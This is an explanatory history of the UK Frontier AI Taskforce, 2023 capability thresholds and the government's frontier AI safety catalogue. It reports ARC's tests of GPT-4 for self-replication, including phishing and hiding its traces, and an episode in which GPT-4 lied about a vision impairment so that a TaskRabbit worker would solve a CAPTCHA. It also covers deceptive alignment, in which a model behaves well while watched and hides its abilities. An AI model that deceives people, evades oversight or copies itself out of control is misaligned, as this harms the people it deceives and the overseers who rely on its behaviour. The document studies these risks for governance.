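# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the government's adoption of threshold-based AI testing in 2023

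## Key terms, dates and the UK's starting position in March 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team in the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities during 2023. That November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK documents, "frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that meant large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

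While the Taskforce tested models, policy and summit teams in the same department worked on what AI companies should do. On 27 October 2023 DSIT published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a catalogue of safety practices. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets danger thresholds in advance, tests whether its models reach them, and pauses if the agreed safeguards are missing. Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for testing frontier models before and after release.

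The government recommended thresholds to companies, but it tied its own testing to model releases.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out the case for such tests in May 2023. General-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so someone has to go looking for the harmful ones. The paper lists nine, among them cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", meaning that a model gets out of its local environment and keeps itself running elsewhere. A separate kind of test, the alignment evaluation, checks whether a model is inclined to use its abilities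 harmfully. The authors' rule of thumb leaves that second matter aside: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. (By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.)

They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of non-profit research groups. None gave a government affiliation.

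GPT-4 had already been tested for self-proliferation. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to the model. ARC's evaluation team, known as ARC Evals and later as METR, tested whether GPT-4 could, without human direction, earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

A language model on its own only produces text. ARC therefore wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that executed the model's code, let it reason step by step, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for a language-model API, could keep itself running and make more copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model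 on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview she gave while leading ARC Evals, Beth Barnes explained how the team chose tasks like these. They imagined the easiest way a model could take over, picked out the hardest steps, and tested those. When GPT-4 failed a step, they considered whether a slightly better tool would have let it succeed, supplied the tool and tried again. A person also acted as the model's web browser, clicking where it directed. Sometimes a person picked the most promising of several outputs, or corrected a hallucination, to see whether the model would succeed without that flaw.

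OpenAI reported that ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. In the phishing task, for example, Barnes said that GPT-4 could lay out the steps of a campaign in some detail but put them in the wrong order, sending the email before building the website it linked to.

In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out). When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. GPT-4 produced the lie itself, but the plan was largely the researchers'. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they had provided the TaskRabbit credentials and suggested hiring a worker. People have often retold the episode as if the model had devised the scheme.

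GPT-4 fell short even with people correcting its mistakes, which makes the failure more informative, but two limitations of the test make it less so. ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of the tasks, and Barnes regarded fine-tuning as really important for finding out what a model can do. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context length and, in some cases, better problem-solving. OpenAI therefore called the experiments preliminary, and wrote that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final model before a reliable judgement was possible.

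Later tests were more systematic. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents could complete only the easiest. OpenAI reported a similar test in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o completed some sub-steps of the replication tasks but none of the full tasks in 100 trials.

### How a threshold turns a result into a decision

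ARC's finding about GPT-4 did not by itself oblige anyone to act. When an interviewer asked Barnes at what point she would tell a lab not to release a model, she said her team was still working out how this would work while it drafted standards.

A threshold, set before the test, defines which result would count as too dangerous and what the developer must then do. In Barnes's provisional version, models smaller than GPT-4 were no concern. For anything significantly more capable, evaluators should check whether the model could plausibly replicate itself, assuming no human resisted. If it could not, the lab could then build a stronger model in small increments, with a check at each. If it could, the lab would need some other safety argument, one it could disclose, before scaling up. Barnes also wanted labs to check before building a larger model, not only before releasing it, because use inside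 the lab could be almost as risky as public use.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, its developer will do Y before going further. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company policy made up of such commitments. ARC Evals and Anthropic used that name in September 2023, and a month later the UK government called the same kind of framework "responsible capability scaling". Some frameworks add a buffer threshold, which is set lower so that the response starts before a model reaches the dangerous level.

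*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives three conditions for a sound threshold: there is a reason why this level of ability makes the harm more likely, experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it, and the parties settle it when they design the test instead of arguing about it during the evaluation. Commercial pressure threatens the last condition most, because a company with a finished model and customers waiting will find reasons to play down a worrying score. Shevlane and colleagues had anticipated this, and advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

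*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by the quantity a developer or regulator chooses to measure.

*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, better data or a new architecture can make a model more capable without extra compute. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats it the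 same way.

A *capability* threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must take specified action. Barnes's replication line is one example. Ability tracks danger more closely than compute does, and evaluators can test for it, though this testing has the difficulties seen in the GPT-4 trial.

*Risk* thresholds, in Koessler and colleagues' strict sense, set the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount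 of economic damage.

In principle this is the best of the three, because harm is what people care about, and a company that must name a number cannot so easily rationalise the risk it is already running. But nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably for AI, and a company that must keep its own estimate under a limit has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, modelling how harm could occur, finding the capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and making that capability the threshold. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on capability tests, with the risk figure as justification.

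The UK catalogue also uses the term "risk threshold", but more loosely, to mean a risk assessment result, set in advance, that triggers specified action to reduce the risk. The result need not be a probability. Koessler and colleagues cite the catalogue as recommending risk thresholds, but say it gives only high-level guidance on them.

### UK policy in March 2023

None of this was UK policy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 29 March, ministers presented Parliament with the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government reasoned that a chatbot summarising a long article presents very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, so each use should be handled by regulators who already understood the sector. They would apply five principles: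 safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government planned no new AI regulator and, initially, no new legislation, so the principles had no statutory force at first.

The government's preference for light, use-by-use regulation of AI was well established by March 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI policy, traces it back to 2016 and through four prime ministers. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. A policy paper of July 2022 asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones.

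The UK government acknowledged in the white paper that its approach was weak on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to many tasks. Large language models, a type of foundation model, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. The government still considered specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature" because it might stifle innovation and hold back adoption. It also thought that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation.

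The white paper suggested that the government might monitor the compute that developers use for training, perhaps with a statutory duty to report models over a certain size. The consultation asked whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool. Such a duty would have set a modest compute threshold, triggering a report. The passages on foundation models proposed no tests for dangerous abilities before release, and no level of ability at which a developer should stop.

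The white paper discusses catastrophic risk only briefly. It proposes a central risk function, a unit that would watch for dangers falling between regulators. According to a box on this function, it would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks. The next paragraph explains that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk. The government had therefore identified these catastrophic risks but had not attached a policy instrument for addressing them.

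The Taskforce was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and its original purpose, according to the white paper, was to build UK capability and secure the benefits of the technology. The UK government's funding announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, made the team responsible for accelerating the country's capability in foundation models.

### March to November 2023

The white paper soon became dated. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, praised much of it in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, but noted how much had happened in AI since March, including heightened concern about society-wide risks. The government also became more active. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's note, dates the Taskforce funding to 24 April. Ritchie and colleagues place the prime minister's meeting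 with company heads in May and the announcement of the summit in June. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the Taskforce had been renamed on 7 September, and a week after the summit they described its outcome in the statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, two days before the catalogue, with a note that it did not represent government policy.

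| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* |
| 24 April | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| May | Downing Street meeting with the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| June | Announcement of the AI Safety Summit |
| 7 September | First progress report; the Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Autumn, before the summit | Request to companies to publish their safety policies |
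| 25 October | Discussion paper on frontier AI capabilities and risks |
| 27 October | The catalogue, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* |
| Late October | Second progress report |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| November, at the summit | Launch of AISI |

Several of the ideas that the government adopted in 2023 were already in circulation. ARC had tested a model for a dangerous ability before the white paper appeared, and by June researchers outside government had published descriptions of how to run such tests and how a result might halt a company's work. The government had money, a department, and the standing to convene companies and other governments. Which parts of the framework did it originate, and which did it take from outside advisers and companies' own policies? Without those people and texts, would it have arrived at a similar framework, a different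 one, or none?

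## The Frontier AI Taskforce: who set it up, who advised it and what it tested

The Taskforce began as an industrial project. When ministers announced its £100 million budget in April 2023, they promised foundation models that would rival ChatGPT, give the UK "sovereign" AI capabilities and be used across the economy. Akin Gump's summary lists health care and education as examples. Six months later, the same team demonstrated at an international summit how AI models might cause harm.

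The plan included safety from the start, in the sense of making models dependable. In the April announcement, which Business Connect Magazine reprinted, the government argued that the greatest capability the UK could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, because the public and businesses would then trust them enough to adopt them. Between May and September, the Taskforce took on the different job of testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

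### From national capability to safety testing

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. They first discussed what AI could do for the UK economy, but Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the autumn summit, and each agreed to give the government his company's latest models before release so that the Taskforce could test them for dangers.

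TIME places the meeting about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, which would be before the Center for AI Safety, the US non-profit behind the declaration, published it on 30 May. Either Sunak knew about the signatures before the public did, or the sources, who spoke to TIME more than a year later, had merged two conversations.

Sunak described the promise more loosely in his June speech to a London technology conference, saying the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Priority access need not mean access before release. According to TIME, officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still working out what it meant. The government was still negotiating the formal access agreements in November.

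On 18 June the government appointed a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. In April he had warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to build "God-like AI" could end in the destruction of the human race, so his appointment suggested that the government was taking such risks more seriously. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research in the run-up to the summit a key focus for the coming months. It also kept the April aims of building UK capability in foundation models and using the opportunities they offered.

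The government modelled the Taskforce on its Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had worked quickly because ministers delegated decisions to it. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Otherwise, the team was an ordinary part of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament for it.

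By 7 September, evaluating risk had largely displaced the taskforce's other purpose. Its first progress report, published that day, announced its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and gave its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth, who wrote the report, explained the change by pointing to the risks of more capable models. A model that approached human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that became better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. He wanted a neutral third party to test for these abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

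### Staff and advisers

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited him, and he paused his PhD to join the department in April, before the meeting with the company heads. Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" many of the UK's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. Rajkumar's position makes him a plausible early source of technical advice inside the department, but Hogarth's tribute does not connect him with a particular decision or text.

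Matt Clifford was the clearest personal link between the Taskforce and the separate team that organised the summit. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. From April he also advised the prime minister and technology secretary on setting up the Taskforce while they looked for a chair. He later became vice-chair of its advisory board and, with Jonathan Black, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Commons hearing on 8 November, contains Clifford's account of his work. He had prepared the summit, including talks with the Chinese government, and was to leave two days after the hearing.

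Ollie Ilott became the Taskforce's director after leading the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street. Before that, he ran the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth put him in charge of the civil servants and praised his ability to build teams. As far as Hogarth described it, Ilott's contribution was administrative, because he knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

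Yarin Gal, who headed a machine learning group at Oxford, joined the Taskforce as research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who works on deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), had the narrower and more temporary task of helping the Taskforce scope its research programme before the summit.

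The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced two more recruits in its second progress report, published on 30 October. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, including safety protocols for the company's future models. Rumman Chowdhury ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had led a large public exercise in attacking generative AI models at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer. She was to work on safety infrastructure and evaluating AI's effects on society.

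Nothing in Hogarth's report suggests that Leung or the Taskforce contributed to the government's catalogue of company safety practices, although her background is close to its subject. The report does not mention the catalogue, which DSIT published on 27 October, three days before the Taskforce announced her arrival. She may have started work before the announcement.

The advisory board calls for the same caution. In September it had seven members:

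- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of ARC and former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
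- Matt Clifford, as vice-chair

Three of the seven advisers came from the national security establishment. Clifford told MPs why a government tester might need such people, arguing that a private company cannot adequately test its model for the most extreme cyber and biological dangers because it does not know enough about the threats. Intelligence agencies know more. This is the best argument for a state testing team rather than another non-profit, and little of it comes from the research groups that had developed dangerous capability evaluations.

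Hogarth listed the board members and their credentials but described no advice they had given. A seat on the board shows that the government wanted a person's advice, or perhaps their reputation, but not that the person wrote or altered a policy. Christiano, for example, had co-founded the organisation that tested GPT-4 for self-replication, and its evaluation team was then helping to develop responsible scaling policies for companies. He quite possibly recommended thresholds to the government, but his board membership alone is not evidence that he did.

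Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, said that the department had got to know Bengio through the board. Bengio then agreed to chair the "State of the Science" report that the countries at the summit commissioned. His membership of the board therefore had a traceable effect on a scientific report, though not on thresholds.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI.

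| Date in 2023 | Years of experience | What the Taskforce reported |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3 | One researcher, Rajkumar |
| 7 September | More than 50 | A growing team, after 11 weeks |
| 30 October | 150 | A research team with triple the capacity, after 18 weeks |

Hogarth qualified the September figure, writing that "if this is our metric for state capacity", the Taskforce had raised it by an order of magnitude. By October he was treating the metric as a standard the Taskforce had promised to hold itself to.

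Total years of experience is a weak measure of a team, because 50 years could mean five veterans or twenty-five people with two years each. Hogarth gave the number of researchers only for June, when there was one. The tripling of "capacity" in October appears to be the same increase as the rise from 50 to 150 years.

It is also unclear what Hogarth counted as a year of experience at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first widely known model of the type that concerned the government, in 2020. Few people could have had more than a handful of years with such systems by 2023, so to reach a total of 150 years, either the team was sizeable or he included earlier machine learning research. He also did not explain how he counted people like Gal, who still held a university post.

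The figure mainly measures the experience that researchers brought to the Taskforce. A researcher with ten years in machine learning may never have tested a model for dangerous abilities. Hogarth's remark that the team had published hundreds of papers at top conferences has the same limitation, and his count included work by partner organisations.

Hogarth called hiring the biggest challenge the Taskforce had faced, since salaries for machine learning researchers had risen sharply and government could not match them. But by September he had recruited people with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three AI safety groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Going from one specialist to a working research group in four months was an achievement for a government department, though the researchers' years of experience are not enough to establish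 how capable the group was.

Downing Street's data science team helped supply the Taskforce's researchers with computing power for fine-tuning models and for interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings. The Taskforce also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would let the researchers run larger experiments. In October the supercomputer had not yet been built.

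### The partners and what they were to test

Hogarth wrote that leading on AI safety "does not mean starting from scratch or working alone". The Taskforce had eleven partner organisations by the end of October.

| Partner | Announced | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluator | September | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit | September | Help to advance the same work; no separate task given |
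| RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation | September | Help to advance the same work; no separate task given |
| Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm | September | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops governance models | September | Help to develop social evaluations of frontier models |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | September | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community |
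| Advai, an AI testing firm | October | None described in the progress report |
| Faculty, an AI company | October | None described in the progress report |
| Gryphon Scientific, a life sciences consultancy | October | None described in the progress report |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | October | Help to understand the risk of losing human control over AI |
| OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source governance software | October | Build infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |

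ARC Evals had the most experience with the work the Taskforce wanted to do. Its test of GPT-4 for self-replication was the best-known dangerous capability evaluation of the time, and it had done similar work with Anthropic. The phrase "just beyond the frontier" implied looking past models already on the market to what the next ones might do. Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training substantially more capable models in the first half of 2024, which left little time to develop tests for them.

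Heidy Khlaaf led the collaboration at Trail of Bits. She specialised in evaluating software for safety-critical systems and had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code, while at OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its two co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang. Apollo Research worked on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well under observation while pursuing a different aim. Such a model might conceal what it can do, so an ordinary capability test could miss it.

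Four of the eleven had a stated task that involved evaluating models or studying a specific danger. Two had supporting roles, and Hogarth described either no task or only a general one for the other five. These tasks were plans, and neither progress report contains a test result or mentions a threshold.

The partnerships are still good evidence that the state's ability to test came from outside organisations. Mian told MPs that the department had worked before the summit with "quite a small set of organisations", some of them small themselves. "We were not trying to do it all in-house", he said, adding that the department was definitely relying on outside expertise. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners of the Taskforce and also supplied staff. Without these groups, the UK government could still have set up a testing team in 2023, but it would have struggled to have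 anything ready by November.

### The summit demonstrations

The Taskforce's first public deadline was the opening day of the Bletchley summit, 1 November. Hogarth announced ten-minute demonstrations in four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. These areas matched the subjects of the first four roundtables that day. He believed the demonstrations would be the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risk that any government had yet given.

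Clifford described one of them, on social bias, to the committee. The researchers varied the cues they gave a model about a user's social class and compared its advice. The model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested the user was working class.

The finding is plausible, and anyone with access to a chatbot could try to reproduce it. But Clifford did not name the model or say how many prompts the researchers had tried or how large the difference was. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a striking difference between two answers may be due to chance.

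Much less became public about the other three demonstrations. Mian gave the subjects of two, misuse and whether AI agents could act autonomously from the people controlling them, but not the methods or results. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the committee could have the presentations, in private if necessary, Mian said he would come back with a response.

Mian told MPs that much of the work had not been peer reviewed or gone through "the full scientific rigour that we would want". He first told Butler that the new institute was in many ways fully up and running, but when she pressed him, he said he would not call it fully operational.

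The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the conclusions of each roundtable. Participants in the misuse discussion thought the latest models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Those discussing loss of control thought current systems were relatively easy to control, because the systems needed human prompting and generally failed to plan over time towards a goal. They concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones.

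The summaries record what participants discussed and do not describe the demonstrations, so these conclusions cannot be treated as the Taskforce's findings. The government published the summaries as chair of the summit, and they do not state its own policy.

The demonstrations had a different purpose from the testing the Taskforce existed to do. Hogarth hoped they would raise awareness of the risks and of the need for coordinated action before companies deployed more capable systems, so researchers could reasonably choose examples that made a danger vivid. An evaluation must also be able to show that the danger is absent, and the evaluator must report that result. In its few months as a Taskforce, the team had shown that it could produce demonstrations quickly, but it had not yet published an evaluation that another researcher could check.

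When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board kept its role, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

### The dispute over influence

By then the choice of people and partners had become controversial. Laurie Clarke set out the case against it in the September 2023 *Politico* article *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. She traced much of the new policy to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Part of the movement regards human extinction through AI as one of the world's most important problems, and its donors have funded much of the research on it.

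Clarke reported that three of the four main partners the Taskforce announced in September had funding from such donors, and that one of them, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Krueger had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and Rajkumar was one of his doctoral students. In June, Clifford had told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government.

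Her most important evidence about where the thresholds came from concerned DSIT's policy teams, which were separate from the Taskforce. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the think tank CLTR, was informally advising several of them and was about to join the department for one day a week ahead of the summit. CLTR had also presented a paper on regulating frontier AI to the prime minister's advisers. An adviser who works with policy officials can influence a policy document more directly than a scientist on a testing team's board.

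The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy, and a spokesperson described Clifford as "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Clarke that groups like his had been petitioning the government about catastrophic risks for years. He was not sure they had become any better at it, and thought that the world had changed. His account is compatible with the movement having had some influence. The release of ChatGPT and the warnings from AI company heads can explain why Sunak wanted to act on AI risk in May 2023, and the movement's preparation can explain why particular people and proposals were available.

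The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It published a briefing on four members, and Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported its findings.

- *Clifford:* Entrepreneur First had raised £130 million the previous year from investors who included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, both co-founders of DeepMind.
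- *Christiano:* He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and The Citizens could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in it. Holden Karnofsky, a former housemate who had been executive director of Open Philanthropy, advised ARC, whose evaluation team was a Taskforce partner.
- *Bengio:* Mila, the Quebec research institute that he founded, had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.
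- *Krueger:* He had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. Google's donations to Mila are typical of how companies support academic AI research, and a rule that excluded everyone with such a link would leave very few experts. Clifford's tie is more serious, because he represented the prime minister at a summit where the government wanted Google DeepMind, among others, to accept testing. Christiano's is also a real concern, because he advised a public body that had chosen a project of his own organisation as a partner. The Citizens did not identify a decision that either tie had changed. Its briefing also wrongly states that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would receive early access to models, when they had promised to provide it.

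Only part of the government's response to such conflicts is public. Hogarth agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe, but the government did not list the companies. A list would have been useful because *Politico* reported that his past investments included Anthropic and Faculty, and Faculty became a Taskforce partner in October. The Taskforce stated that DSIT's normal conflict of interest policy applied to everyone else. Byline Times reported that DSIT did not respond to a question about what this meant in practice.

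Some critics feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Clifford rejected the charge before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He told MPs that, under the government's approach, anyone building something unusually powerful should face extra scrutiny. Very large corporations, but not small businesses, had to give access to their models for safety testing.

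Clifford's reply is a good answer to one version of the charge, that large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. It does not address another version, which is about who decides what counts as a danger. If the companies and researchers closest to frontier models set the agenda, the government may test for the harms that interest them and neglect others, whoever bears the cost of testing. The Taskforce was open to this criticism because it depended on companies for voluntary access to their models and on a small research community for its methods.

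The third complaint was that the Taskforce and the summit neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some civil society groups also felt shut out. Mian thought the contrast between civil society groups focused on present harms and technical organisations focused on existential ones had been "massively oversold". He pointed to the published list of civil society organisations at the summit, which he thought favoured neither kind of risk. Clifford rejected reports that the summit had excluded bias, citing the demonstration on social class.

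The Taskforce's record partly supports them. One of its four demonstration areas was societal harm, the Collective Intelligence Project worked on social evaluations, and Chowdhury joined to study AI's effects on society. But most of the partners whose research tasks were described worked on cyberattacks, autonomous AI or loss of control.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked whether the UK institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters such as discrimination by algorithms, as the US government planned for its own AI safety institute to do. Mian answered that it was too early to say. It also emerged at the hearing that the government had abolished the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the same year that it assembled a board of experts on frontier AI. Mian explained that the members' terms had ended, and Clark replied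 that it is normal to replace people when their appointments end.

This criticism continued after the Taskforce ended. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites Clarke's article in arguing that existential risk became a central concern in 2023 and often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI. The institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, holds that this drew attention away from passing policy and enforcing existing laws. The claim is hard to test for the UK. The government decided in its March white paper not to legislate at first, before existential risk became prominent in its policy. The later focus on frontier AI therefore cannot have caused that decision, though it may have made it easier to maintain.

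Sunak gave the critics another argument in October 2025, when, after leaving office, he became a paid adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies whose heads he had met in May 2023. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted jobs taken by former ministers, warned of a reasonable concern that the role could be seen to offer unfair access and influence within the UK government. It told him not to lobby the government on the company's behalf. Sunak said he would give his earnings to charity. The committee's warning was about the influence he could offer Anthropic as a former prime minister, and an appointment more than two years after the meeting is not evidence that he favoured the company in 2023.

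## What the government's catalogue said about capability scaling and evaluation

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists steps AI companies could take to keep their most advanced models safe. DSIT published it on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. Leading companies published their own safety policies the same day, after Donelan requested them in September. DSIT intended the catalogue partly as a companion for people reading those policies.

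DSIT described the catalogue as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it should not be treated as mandatory government policy. It did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and thought the companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. It also warned that some practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

The catalogue lists nine processes. Responsible capability scaling contains the thresholds. Model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses) covers the tests that would show whether a model had reached a threshold. The other seven deal with reporting to governments and others, security, vulnerability reports from outsiders, marking AI-generated material, safety research, misuse, and training data. Many leading companies had already promised in July 2023 to carry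 out six of the nine, including evaluation but not capability scaling.

Outside readers soon treated the catalogue as a standard rather than a menu of options. In a rapid review that October, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices across the nine processes, called them best practices that companies should be following, and graded six companies against them. The University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* described the catalogue as an "ambitious 42-point outline". Yet UK officials had said in the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that safety best practices for frontier AI did not exist yet. The catalogue's wording added to the confusion because DSIT wrote most of the recommendations as instructions, such as "Prepare to pause training runs", and then softened the details with "may" and "could".

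### Risk assessment and thresholds

The capability scaling chapter lists seven practices in roughly the order a company would need them, beginning with risk assessment. The UK government wanted companies to assess a model before developing it as well as before deploying it, because a trained model can do harm without going on sale. Someone might steal or leak it, or it might cause damage while the company's own staff were using it.

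DSIT suggested that the assessment consider unlikely but severe harms as well as the model's benefits. It would draw on test results, evidence from earlier models, forecasts and outside experts. DSIT also suggested that the company reassess the risk if it later fine-tuned the model or connected it to new tools.

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) give the closest outside reading of this chapter in *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They split the seven practices into 27 smaller ones and picked out eight, including rigorous risk assessment, that at least half of the team considered essential to any scaling policy. They favoured combining forecasts with tests, since a forecast gives a company time to act but is hard to get right, while a test shows what the model can do now.

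Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities, because someone else might get more out of it than the evaluator did by using different prompts or tools. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers improved a language model's answers by offering it a $300,000 tip.

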